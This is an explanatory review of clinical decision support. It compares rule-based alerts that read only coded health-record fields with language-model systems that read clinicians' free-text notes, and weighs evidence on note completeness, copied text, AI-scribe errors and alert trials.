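# Clinical decision support without the clinical notes: what rule-based systems miss, and whether language models can use the notes safely

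## What decision support reads, and the case for reading the notes

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians about a particular patient, for example by warning that two drugs interact or reminding them that a vaccination is due. The first systems date from the 1970s and were mostly academic projects. Today the software usually runs inside the electronic health record, the database where a hospital or clinic keeps patient information. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) reports that 41% of US hospitals with an electronic record also had decision support in 2013.

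Most current decision support is rule-based, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*. People write fixed if-then conditions, and the software shows an alert when a patient's data meet them. The rules use structured data, meaning coded entries such as diagnosis codes, drug orders and laboratory values. They don't use free-text notes, where clinicians record what happened to a patient and why. Language models, which are AI systems that can read and write prose, now make it practical to use the notes as well. Whether decision support should depend on the notes is disputed.

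### How a rule fires

Two years ago, a doctor prescribed atorvastatin to a hypothetical 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Atorvastatin is a statin, a type of drug that lowers cholesterol and the risk of heart attack and stroke. Her thighs began to ache and she stopped taking it. She declined a different statin, and the doctor cancelled the order and described this in two sentences in the progress note, but did not change the allergy list. Now she is back for a routine visit. The clinic's software shows an alert recommending a statin for any patient between 40 and 75 who has a diabetes diagnosis and no active statin order.

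Every rule needs a trigger, the moment at which the software checks it. *CDS Hooks*, HL7's technical standard for connecting decision support to record systems, calls the trigger a "hook". Opening a patient's chart or signing an order can be a hook. The record system then sends the decision support service the patient's identifier and the data the service asked for in advance (the "prefetch"). The service requests each piece of data with a query; one of HL7's examples retrieves the latest result of a blood test for long-term glucose by the test's code number. The service evaluates its conditions and returns a "card", the message that the clinician may see on the screen. HL7 expects an answer in about half a second, and a service receives only data that it requested and has permission to read.

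For the woman with diabetes, the service would request her date of birth, coded conditions and drug orders. She is 58, has the code for type 2 diabetes on her problem list (the running list of her conditions), and has no active statin order, so the alert appears. The doctor remembers the aching thighs, or finds them in the note, and dismisses the alert, which counts as an override. At the next visit the alert appears again. Repeated alerts like this lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to all alerts, including the ones that matter.

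The alert worked as designed, and the medicine behind the rule is sound. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline in March 2026. According to the text reproduced in Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), adults aged 40 to 75 with diabetes and no cardiovascular disease should take a moderate-intensity statin. The guideline separately recommends that adults with diabetes who have had side effects they or their doctors attribute to statins start ezetimibe, bempedoic acid or an antibody drug against the protein PCSK9, all of which lower cholesterol by other means. Because of the two sentences in the progress note, a doctor who follows the guideline would raise ezetimibe with this woman, but the alert recommends a statin.

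Real rules have more exclusions than the one-line version. Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a randomized trial of a statin reminder with 3,332 primary care patients. *Statin Reminders for Improving Prescribing in Primary Care*, the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists the exclusions, including a current prescription for a statin or one of several alternatives, a statin allergy or adverse effect, severe liver or kidney disease, pregnancy, and palliative care. According to Biotech Hunter's copy of the entry, the reminder gives the reasons for recommending a statin, offers a ready-made order, and lets clinicians who don't want to prescribe pick a reason from a list. If the invented patient's doctor had entered "atorvastatin: muscle pain" on the allergy list, a rule with Vanderbilt's exclusions could have excluded her. But those exclusions don't cover a patient who simply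 doesn't want the drug. What a rule misses depends partly on what clinicians code and partly on which codes the rule's designers thought to check.

The first of these failures can affect many patients. Sutton and colleagues describe a system that reminded doctors to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen. It relied on the problem list, but 71% of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy" had no entry for it on that list.

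### Fields and prose

*Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative Processing* (Livieratos, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians use free text for histories, symptoms, care plans and whatever else the codes cannot express. This text is scattered across progress notes, referral letters, records of telephone calls, admission histories, and the discharge summaries that sum up a hospital stay for whoever treats the patient next. *Use of a Novel Natural Language Processing Utility to Extract Structured Data* (Culhane, 2025) reports that around 80% of record data is unstructured, and that many codes exist for billing, so their categories follow financial needs more than clinical ones.

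Coded fields are especially poor at recording why a treatment decision was made. When a drug disappears from the order list, the list shows that the prescription ended, but not whether the cause was muscle pain, cost or a change of mind. *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* reports that such reasons are rarely coded in any standard way and that clinicians who record them typically do so in prose. Some reasons are never recorded. *Reasons for non-acceptance of statin therapy by patients at high cardiovascular risk* examined 505 patients whose records showed that they had declined a statin. For 293 of them (58%), a clinician had written down why. The most common reasons were that the patient preferred to change diet and exercise habits, disliked medicines in general or already took too many. The records of the other 212 gave no reason, so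 no software could have found one there.

### Matching words

Programmers were extracting facts from notes long before language models existed. The simplest method searches for strings of characters. To find acute respiratory infections, *Combining Free Text and Structured Electronic Medical Record Entries* searched 76,500 clinic notes for 186 synonyms, variants and common misspellings of the symptoms, and counted a visit as positive if its notes mentioned two or more symptoms.

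A mention of a condition does not show that the patient has it, though, because doctors also write down what a patient does not have, as in "no chest pain". *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) describes NegEx, a program that looks for such negations one sentence at a time. It first marks every term that appears in a standard medical vocabulary. Then it looks for one of a few dozen negation phrases, such as "no" or "without", and treats a term as absent if no more than five words or terms separate the two. In "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", the word "no" therefore applies to both cyanosis and edema. A separate list contains phrases that only look like negations, such as "not ruled out" and "gram-negative".

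A fixed window can mark a finding as absent when the patient has it. Another of their sentences reads, "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia." The patient has sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, but only four words separate it from "no", so the five-word window, applied as they describe it, would mark it as absent too.

To measure how often NegEx went wrong, three physicians judged 1,235 findings in 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries. They marked 343 findings as absent, which NegEx was meant to detect, and the other 892 as present or unclear. NegEx's results illustrate the three measures that most studies of note-reading software use. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

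| Measure | Definition | NegEx |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of true cases that the system finds | 267 of 343 = 77.8% |
| Specificity | share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves alone | 843 of 892 = 94.5% |
| Positive predictive value | share of the system's positive findings that are correct | 267 of 316 = 84.5% |

The older program that NegEx replaced had only six negation phrases and treated every term from the phrase to the end of the sentence as negated. It found more of the absent findings than NegEx did (88.3%), but its positive predictive value was only 68.4%. Most extraction software has to trade sensitivity against positive predictive value, and which to favor depends on how the output will be used.

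Besides being negated, a condition mentioned in a note may lie in the past, be hypothetical, or belong to somebody else, such as the patient's mother. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to these cases. Culhane's recent program, NoteLP, sorts each mention into current, past, absent, suspected or a different meaning ("lupus anticoagulant" is not the disease lupus). If a phrase isn't in its library, a person classifies it and adds it. Such methods can work very well, but someone has to prepare them for each condition. A telephone note reading "legs like lead since the cholesterol tablet, has binned them" contains neither "statin" nor "muscle pain", so a word-matching program finds nothing in it unless someone foresaw the wording.

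### Two uses of a language model

A language model does not need a phrase list. It relates each word to the others in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, so it can connect "legs like lead" with "the cholesterol tablet". It then writes its output piece by piece, each time estimating what is likely to come next. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces both the strengths and the failures of these models to this mechanism, which produces fluent text but does not guarantee that the text is true. The output may include statements that the source does not support (hallucinations) or leave out relevant facts (omissions).

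Years of notes may not fit into a model's context window. *EHR-RAG* (2026) compares several ways around this. The crudest, and a common one, cuts the record off where the window is full. Another is retrieval, in which software selects the parts of the record that seem most relevant to the question and passes only those to the model. In more elaborate versions, the model runs further searches after seeing the first results. Each method can leave out the fact that matters. If recent notes fill the window, the invented patient's two-year-old progress note is left out. If the retrieval step looks for passages about statins, a remark about a "cholesterol tablet" may rank too low to be selected. The model would then recommend atorvastatin even though it had correctly read everything it received.

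Developers now use language models in decision support in two ways. In one, called extraction, the model turns a statement in a note into a coded fact, and a conventional rule then decides what to do. The idea is older than the models. *Automation of a problem list using natural language processing* proposed converting narrative text into coded entries because decision support needed them. In a current example, Siru Liu, Adam Wright and colleagues at Vanderbilt tried to improve automated advice on statins. According to VUMC News' *AI finds patient-level statin barriers in clinical notes* (2026), they processed one month of notes, 197,761 documents on 47,192 adults, in three stages. A word-matching filter with a sensitivity of 100% selected possibly relevant notes. A language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken) discarded the false hits with a specificity of 97.3%.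 The model then sorted the rest into intolerance, medical contraindication and refusal or postponement by the patient.

There is a good arithmetical reason for so much filtering. The team found documented intolerance in 6.4% of all patients and contraindications in only 0.7%, and the rarer a condition is, the more false alarms swamp the true findings. If prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, then

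positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

If a single-stage extractor had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, about 55% of its positive findings would be correct at a prevalence of 6.4%, but only about 11% at a prevalence of 0.7%. Vanderbilt's classifier did much better than that on the notes that passed the filters. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 100, was 99 for intolerance, 86 for refusal and 81 for contraindications, the rarest group.

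For the invented patient, extraction would yield two coded facts, "statin intolerance" and "declined statin". The clinic would add a line to its rule so that either fact blocks the alert, and could write another rule that suggests ezetimibe. A pharmacist who doubted the result could look up the sentence behind each code. Extraction can run overnight, so the rule still runs in half a second. But somebody must decide beforehand which facts to extract. If the note also mentioned that the ache began the week the woman took up hill running, that would bear on whether the statin caused the ache, but no rule has a field for it.

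In the second design, the language model reads the whole record, prose and fields together, and writes the advice itself. Nobody then has to foresee a detail like hill running. But the model also has to apply medical guidelines, and it can fail at that even when it reads the record correctly. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports a case from English general practice. A 67-year-old man had a clinic blood pressure of 140/90, taken 19 months earlier, and home readings of 124/76. The system recommended starting the blood pressure drug ramipril, although the guidelines treat home readings as more accurate and would not support treatment here. A rule that preferred home readings could not have made this mistake, provided that someone had coded the home readings.

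Hanna and Medford (2025), in *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator*, expect AI to go further, with agents that retrieve data, plan, and carry out tasks such as adjusting a prescription. As a model takes over more of the work, people have fewer chances to check individual facts.

### The case for reading notes

Each step in the argument for reading the notes, from the contents of a record to the health of a patient, needs its own kind of evidence.

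1. Notes hold facts and reasons that the fields lack. Researchers test this by comparing the two parts of the record for the same patients, as in the count of missing splenectomies.
2. Advice is worse without those facts. This does not follow from the first claim, because the doctor may know the history already and lose nothing but a few seconds on a useless alert. It takes studies of which alerts clinicians override, and whether they were right to.
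3. Models can recover the facts accurately. Here researchers run a model on past records and compare its output with the judgment of trained reviewers, as the Vanderbilt team did.
4. Errors in the notes do not mislead the models. Tests against reviewers cannot settle this. If a note is wrong, the reviewer and the model both read the wrong statement, they agree, and the model gets full marks. Experimenters have to plant false or outdated statements and watch what happens to the advice.
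5. Clinicians catch the errors that remain. The worry here is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. To measure it, researchers give clinicians advice that they know to be wrong and count how many follow it.
6. Patients gain. Only trials that follow what happens to patients can show this, and they are scarce. Of the 54 publications that Livieratos and colleagues reviewed, 8% were randomized or prospective interventional trials, and 65% were themselves reviews.

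A hospital can tolerate a weak result on the fifth claim if the results on the third and fourth are very strong, since few errors would then reach the clinician. But good results on one claim are not evidence for the others, so high extraction accuracy, the easiest to measure, does not show that the last claim holds.

### The case for staying with rules

Defenders of rules value their predictability, since the same fields always produce the same alert. An auditor can read a rule's conditions, and when it goes wrong, someone can trace the fault to a condition or a data entry and correct it for every patient at once. Language models are much less predictable and harder to inspect. Livieratos and colleagues list variable reproducibility and sensitivity to the wording of instructions among the models' main problems, and Culhane objects that researchers cannot examine how a model arrived at a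 result. Culhane's alternative, NoteLP, reads notes with rules that people can inspect. On eleven conditions in intensive care records, it had an average sensitivity of 0.98, against 0.65 for billing codes. The result is evidence that notes can be used without a language model, but a researcher had to build and check the phrase library for each condition, and the records came from a single hospital.

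The other objection is that the notes themselves can be unreliable. Clinicians paste text from one note into the next, so a sentence written in 2021 can appear in a 2026 note as if it were new. Hanna and Medford warn that inconsistent documentation and fragmented records lead to unreliable AI output. Livieratos and colleagues cite a study across several specialties that found hallucinated content in 20% of notes written by physicians and 31% of notes written by AI. As clinics use AI to write more of their notes, more of the text that models read will be AI-written.

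The harm from such errors depends on whether they add an unnecessary alert or suppress a useful one. Suppose the woman with diabetes tried a low dose of rosuvastatin last year, tolerated it well, and let the prescription lapse when she moved house. Her new doctor's note still carries the old line about aching thighs. The software correctly extracts the intolerance from the note, the rule blocks the alert, and she goes without a drug that would lower her risk of a heart attack. Under the old rule, her doctor would have seen the alert, which is usually an annoyance but would have been correct in this case. A wrongly suppressed alert is also harder to catch than an unnecessary one, because nothing shows the doctor that it is missing. Advocates of note reading can answer that the software should show the doctor the old sentence and its date and leave the decision there, but this safeguard depends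 on whether clinicians check.

Another way to get reasons into the fields, without reading any prose, is to ask doctors for them. In *Electronic Health Record Alerts to Improve Lipid Lowering*, Karalis, Richter and colleagues (2026) studied a network of cardiology practices around Philadelphia that replaced a dismissible cholesterol alert with one that doctors could not close without acting on it or giving a reason. The most common reason for not stepping up treatment, given in 41.7% of cases, was that the patient had no current cholesterol test. A rule can use such an answer immediately. However, the alert adds a step in the middle of a visit every time it appears, and a fixed list of reasons covers only those that its designers thought of.

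## What notes contain that coded fields do not

The count of missing splenectomies covered a single condition. *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* (Seinen, Kors and colleagues, 2025) compared codes with notes for every kind of entry. It used a Dutch general practice database and included 1.8 million patients with records from January 2021 to January 2024.

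### A comparison of 1.8 million records

A coded entry is already a single fact, but software has to extract facts from a note. The researchers used MedSpaCy, a program that looks up the words of a note in a very large medical vocabulary and applies context rules like ConText's. It extracted 635 million concepts from 96 million notes, while the coded fields held 132 million entries. For the comparison, they kept the 502 million concepts that the context rules had not flagged, so "no fever" did not count as a mention of fever.

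A search for identical terms would have missed many matches, because a doctor may pick the code "Fracture: hand/foot bone" and write about a closed fracture of the hand. The researchers therefore used embeddings. A language model trained on biomedical terms converts each description into a list of 768 numbers, and descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists A and B is the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1:

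similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The researchers paired every coded entry with the most similar concept in the same patient's notes, and every concept in the notes with the most similar code. To decide how similar a pair must be to count as a match, they judged 1,764 pairs by hand and looked for the cutoff that best separated the similar pairs from the rest. The best cutoff was between 0.55 and 0.65, depending on the sample, and they chose 0.65, the strictest.

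At that cutoff, 13% of the concepts in the notes had a match among the patient's codes, and 42% of the coded entries had a match in the notes. Within a single visit, the figures were 7% and 25%. Most of what the program found in the notes was missing from the codes, but more than half of the coded entries had no match in the notes either. For example, a measurement taken at the practice may appear only in the codes, while an observation in a hospital's letter to the doctor may appear only in the text.

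The 13% figure overstates the gap that matters for decision support. Dutch doctors choose codes from a limited list, while the program could extract any term in the vocabulary, including many that no rule would need. If a doctor writes that a patient sleeps badly and is looking after a grandchild, the program may count several uncoded concepts. The overlap was much larger for diagnoses and other conditions: 36% of the conditions in the notes had a matching code, and 75% of the coded conditions appeared in the notes. The 75% may be too high because the free text included remarks that doctors attach to condition codes, and these remarks often repeat the code.

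The matching also ignores dates, so a cough in a 2021 note can match a code for a cough in 2023. And because it compares concepts one at a time, it misses the links between them. From "stopped atorvastatin, thighs ached" the program would extract a drug and a symptom. If both have a matching code somewhere in the record, the sentence would count as fully coded, although no field links the symptom to the decision to stop the drug. The study therefore measures how many facts the notes add but cannot measure how many reasons they add.

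### Where the 80% figure comes from

Many papers, including Culhane's, state that around 80% of record data is unstructured. According to Seinen and colleagues, who cite a 2013 article by Murdoch and Detsky, *The inevitable application of big data to health care*, that figure is based on business data rather than a count of patient records.

The Dutch counts happen to be close to it. Concepts extracted from notes made up 83% of all data points (635 million of 768 million). But the share was 92% for depression visits, where the median visit produced one coded entry, and 54% for type 2 diabetes visits, where it produced six. A smaller vocabulary would have lowered all three percentages. No single figure describes health records in general, and software that reads notes probably has more to add in mental health care than in a diabetes clinic.

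### Complications after a stroke

A German registry covers patients whose doctors removed a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. At four points, from the treatment to a follow-up after 90 days, hospital staff fill in a form with categories for common complications and a free-text box for others. Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Complications*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to sort 9,146 free-text entries into 89 categories. On 300 entries they had not used to develop the method, the model's F1 score was 96.5 out of 100 against the consensus of two clinicians. The clinicians saw the model's labels before reaching that consensus, which may have biased them toward the model's answers.

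The researchers counted 16,359 complications other than death among 18,069 patients. Staff had recorded 54.3% only in free text, 41.2% only in coded fields, and 4.5% in both. The overlap is small partly because the form's free-text box is meant for complications that the categories leave out. Of the 8,891 complications found only in the text, 7,546 were of types that had no field, most often pneumonia, urinary tract infection and delirium. Adding new fields to the form could capture those without a language model.

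The comparison is fairer for the eight types of complication that had a comparable field. The fields held 6,867 of the 8,212 recorded instances (84%), and the text held 2,077 (25%). The text added 1,345 complications that staff had not entered in the fields, but software that read only the text would have missed three quarters of the total.

Asperger and colleagues tested whether the extra facts improved predictions of which patients would have little or no disability 90 days after a stroke. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. A model that used age, stroke severity and similar data had an AUC of 0.797. Adding the number of complications recorded in the coded fields raised it to 0.819, and adding the specific complications from both the fields and the notes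 raised it to 0.843. Some of the second increase may come from specifying the complications and not from using the notes, because the earlier model had only a count.

The gain nearly vanished when the researchers gave the model newer information. Once the model also had the individual complication fields and the patient's stroke severity score from 24 hours after treatment, the text added 0.004. With the score at discharge it added 0.002, and for predicting death it added nothing. A severity score taken at discharge already reflects most of the harm from the complications. But forecasting disability is a narrow test, because a doctor has to know about a pneumonia to treat it, even if that knowledge doesn't improve the forecast.

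### Gaps and errors in both formats

Problem lists, which many rules depend on, are often incomplete. Poulos, Zhu and Shah (2021), in *Data gaps in electronic health record (EHR) systems*, audited the records of 516 patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 at a London teaching hospital, one year after it had introduced a new record system. The problem lists held 2,841 diagnoses, and the auditors found 1,722 more by reading the notes by hand, so the lists had contained 62.3% of the total. The audit did not count diagnoses missing from the notes, and it covered the first peak of the pandemic, which was not a normal time for record-keeping.

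Such gaps arise partly because structured entry takes work. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* (Jiang-Kells, Brandreth and colleagues, 2025), from the same hospital, describes it as slow and as a burden on the conversation with the patient. Incomplete lists also discourage clinicians from updating them. Earlier research summarized in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* drew on observation and interviews with 63 clinicians. Some had stopped updating lists because the lists were so incomplete, and as the lists got worse, others gave up too.

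Some missing diagnoses can be found without searching the notes. The same research team wrote rules that infer a diagnosis from other coded data. If a patient takes the diabetes drug metformin and has a long-term glucose result of 9.2%, the software infers diabetes and prompts the doctor to add it to the problem list. In a trial at one site, such prompts increased additions to the list by 300% for the 17 conditions covered. Notes also contain much that clinicians don't want on a problem list. When the London hospital introduced software that suggests diagnoses from notes, it set the program to read only sections laid out like lists and ignore running prose, because clinicians wanted to avoid many irrelevant suggestions.

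These comparisons count what is present but give little evidence of whether it is correct. *Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?* (Chuang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checked both formats against expert diagnoses. The study covered 4,542 visits to two academic dental centers in 2021, all of them visits at which the dentist should have recorded a diagnosis of gum health or disease. For a sample of about 20%, two specialists reviewed the charts and agreed on the correct diagnosis.

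| | Center 1 | Center 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in the coded field | 80.3% | 50.4% |
| Diagnosis in the note | 84.5% | 34.7% |
| Diagnosis in neither | 4.4% | 35.8% |
| Coded diagnosis matched the specialists | 44.5% | 48.9% |
| Diagnosis in the note matched the specialists | 50.9% | 51.6% |

Chuang and colleagues used a language model to read gum disease diagnoses in clinical notes and compared them with the coded fields at two centers. Neither format was reliably more complete, and each was right about half the time. The notes were slightly more accurate at both centers, but the difference could be due to chance. On a measure that penalizes large errors more heavily, the notes did clearly better at one center and somewhat better at the other. Where the two formats disagreed, the coded field gave the milder stage in 68% of cases. Some of the notes' apparent errors may be the language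 model's. Chuang and colleagues also point out that the classification was only a few years old at the time.

When a visit had both a code and a written diagnosis, the two agreed 85% of the time, but each matched the specialists' diagnosis only about half the time, so both must often have been wrong about the same visit. This is unsurprising if the same dentist recorded both at that visit. Agreement between a note and a code is therefore weak evidence that either is correct, and reading the note cannot fix a mistaken diagnosis.

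### Do notes record reasoning?

Notes can explain why clinicians and patients made their decisions. Stopped drugs are a good test of this, because researchers can identify the patients who stopped and then search for the reason. In *Reasons for discontinuing insulin and factors associated with insulin discontinuation*, a study of people with type 2 diabetes, most of the reasons researchers found were in narrative notes. Relatively few patients had a reason recorded in the coded fields.

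Notes often don't say why a patient stopped taking a drug. *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* studied patients who had bought a statin or a diabetes drug and then did not buy it again for at least a year. A language model searched the case histories that doctors wrote in the year after the last purchase. Of 27,290 histories in the statin group, 233 (0.9%) named the drug and gave a reason for stopping. These came from 185 people, or 2.5% of patients in the group. For diabetes drugs, the shares were 2.6% of histories and 8.8% of patients.

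To check whether the model had overlooked any reasons, a medical expert read 100 statin histories in which it had found none. None of them stated both the drug and a reason. With a sample of 100, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, but even then fewer than one history in twenty would contain both. The researchers did not search other parts of the notes, which may hold more reasons. Documentation habits may also differ between health systems, since the Vanderbilt team found statin intolerance in a larger share of its patients using a single month of notes.

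The Estonian researchers also tried to establish who had made the decision. This matters for advice because a doctor can discuss a statin again with a patient who gave up on it, but should not if another doctor stopped it for safety reasons. The model was less reliable at this than at classifying reasons, with F1 scores of 64 to 78 against 81 to 84. The researchers had no separate category for patient preference and placed personal choice under "nonmedical reasons", together with cost, cultural beliefs and difficulty obtaining the drug. The study of patients who declined a statin was more encouraging, with a written reason in 58% of records, but there the clinician had at least discussed the drug and recorded the refusal, whereas a patient who stops collecting a prescription may never tell anyone why.

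Notes can also express doubt, which a diagnosis code cannot easily do. A clinician can write "possible pneumonia" or list several candidates in order of likelihood, but many don't. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* examined working diagnoses at a British acute hospital. About half consisted of a single diagnosis, and nearly three quarters of those contained no sign of uncertainty, though some of these cases may have been straightforward. A fifth of the single diagnoses only named a symptom, a physical sign or a laboratory result. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, a systematic review, found only two studies that had measured written uncertainty in patient charts. Those studies looked for signs such as "maybe", "unclear", question marks and overly broad lists of possible diagnoses.

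The most direct evidence on reasoning comes from medical education. Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, had clinicians rate 1,397 admission notes by trainee doctors at two American medical centers on a three-point scale for how well each note explained the reasoning behind its diagnoses. Across the four sets of notes, 40% to 53% received the top score and 10% to 29% the lowest. Doctors are most expected to argue for a diagnosis in an admission note, so routine progress notes may well score lower. The scale rates the explanation, so a note with a top score can still reach the wrong conclusion.

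Notes omit much of what patients say. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits in the US veterans' health system with the notes. The discussion of issues the patient raised was accurately reflected in 31 notes, and the discussion of issues the clinician raised in 21. Most notes left out some aspect of the visit.

This evidence suggests that the free text of notes is usually the only place where the reason for a decision could be recorded, and that for many decisions it isn't recorded there either. Software that reads notes should therefore not treat a missing reason as evidence that there was none. For example, a patient may have had a good reason to stop a statin even if the note doesn't give one.

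### Copied text

A reason that does appear in a note may be old. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured repetition in 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system, counting a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Slightly under half of the duplicated text came from another author.

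Some researchers regard copying text from earlier notes as a sensible response to badly designed software. Record systems require a new document for every visit and every author, so a clinician who wants an important fact to stay visible has to copy it forward. As a result, a reader may not be able to tell whether a repeated sentence is there because it is still true and important or because nobody deleted it.

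Some repetition comes from templates rather than copying. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that in 2018 clinicians directly typed 29.4% of the average outpatient note and copied 14.7%, while templates produced the other 55.9%. Templates often import coded data, such as the current medication list, into the note. Software that finds a drug in such a list has only retrieved the coded data again. For this reason, *Auditable large language model curation of clinical notes*, a study of weight-loss and diabetes drugs, did not accept an automatically inserted medication list as proof that a patient was taking a drug.

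In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) examined how often copied text is wrong in an Oregon intensive care unit. They sorted the text of 60,127 notes by origin, as Wang, Khanna and Najafi had done in a 2017 study of progress notes. The copied share of trainee doctors' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer then checked the copied passages in 173 notes against drug administration records, orders and imaging reports, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 149 of the notes (86%).

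Of the 521 errors, 320 were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 143 contradicted the records. The other 58 were outdated statements, the only type that became more frequent as the share of copied text rose. One note still described an improving oxygen measurement and a plan to stop the heart drug dobutamine, although the measurement had since fallen and doctors had restarted the drug. A single reviewer made these judgments, and the study did not assess whether any error affected a patient.

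Outdated statements, like the old line about aching thighs in the invented patient's record, are the most troublesome for decision support. Many of the errors in the study were found by comparing the notes with coded orders and drug records, so software that reads both could run some of the same checks.

Billing affects the notes too. Steinkamp and colleagues say that billing and legal requirements influence how clinicians write. Grattan and colleagues note that hospitals' quality reviews often check, for billing purposes, whether documentation exists but not whether it is accurate. Neither team measured how much of the text was written because of billing. Culhane makes the same complaint about diagnosis codes, so switching from codes to notes does not avoid the problem.

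### Notes that AI drafts

Clinicians increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published count of errors in AI-drafted notes. Its authors work for Tortus, which makes such a scribe. They had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, write notes from 25 consultation transcripts under 18 configurations, starting with prompts from the Tortus product. Doctors then compared all 450 notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence.

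Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Doctors rated 84 of these as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out the content of 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major. The two rates have different denominators, and a transcript contains many sentences that no note needs, so counts per note are easier to compare. On average there was one major hallucination for every five notes and one major omission for every one and a half. If the hallucinations fell at random, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about 35% of notes contained at least one, close to the 31% of AI-written notes in the study that Livieratos and colleagues cite.

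Results depended heavily on the instructions. One of the best configurations produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. Another, which made the model list the facts before writing, produced 25 major hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best configurations make fewer errors than people do, based on an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. But they refined their prompts on the same 25 transcripts they used for scoring, so the best results are probably somewhat better than the model would achieve on new transcripts. Over all 18 configurations, the model made about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, so its omission rate was close to the human one.

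Reports from clinics are less precise. In an outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those said they occurred frequently. These are shares of staff, not notes, so they don't give an error rate. The invented text concerned medications, drug allergies, blood pressure, weight and smoking status, all common inputs to decision support rules. Clinicians lack the time to check every note. During the two-month pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians formally evaluated 356 of 7,545 notes.

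Comparing a note with the transcript also misses errors made earlier, such as an interpreter's mistakes, because the note can match what the interpreter said and still misreport the patient. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 were mistakes in translating the patient's words. One scribe reproduced eight of these and the other reproduced all ten.

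*For the record*, a review of AI scribes, reports that their notes score well for organization and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them. A more thorough note might contain reasons that a hurried doctor would have left out, but some of those reasons may not be the doctor's. One doctor in the outpatient trial complained that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". If a doctor signs such a note without correcting it, a decision support system that reads it later cannot distinguish the scribe's guess from the doctor's judgment.

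## How alerts that ignore the notes perform in practice

Notes are incomplete and sometimes wrong, so the case for using them depends partly on how badly decision support does without them. The evidence on this comes mainly from controlled trials, which compare care with and without the software, and from hospitals' logs of alerts and clinicians' responses.

### What the trials found

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials, with 1.2 million patients, that compared clinicians who saw on-screen advice in their usual record system with clinicians who did not. The advice raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). The median share in the control groups was 39.4%, so a typical system would raise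 it to about 45%, and more than half of patients would still not receive the recommended care.

A quarter of the trials reported gains of more than 10 points, and one reported a gain of 62. Gains were 4.8 points larger in trials where clinicians had to acknowledge the alert and give a reason for not following it, and 4.4 points larger in trials where they could carry out the advice from within the alert. The trials also differed in other ways, so these features may not have caused the larger gains, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation in results. Only 17 of the 122 trials took alert fatigue into account.

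Patients' health changed much less than their care did. In the thirty trials that counted clinical results, such as how many patients reached a blood pressure target, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care* (Tsang, Planner and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 1% of medication errors lead to an adverse drug event, which helps to explain the small improvement. Software that prevents many errors may therefore prevent few injuries, and a trial needs many patients to detect the difference.

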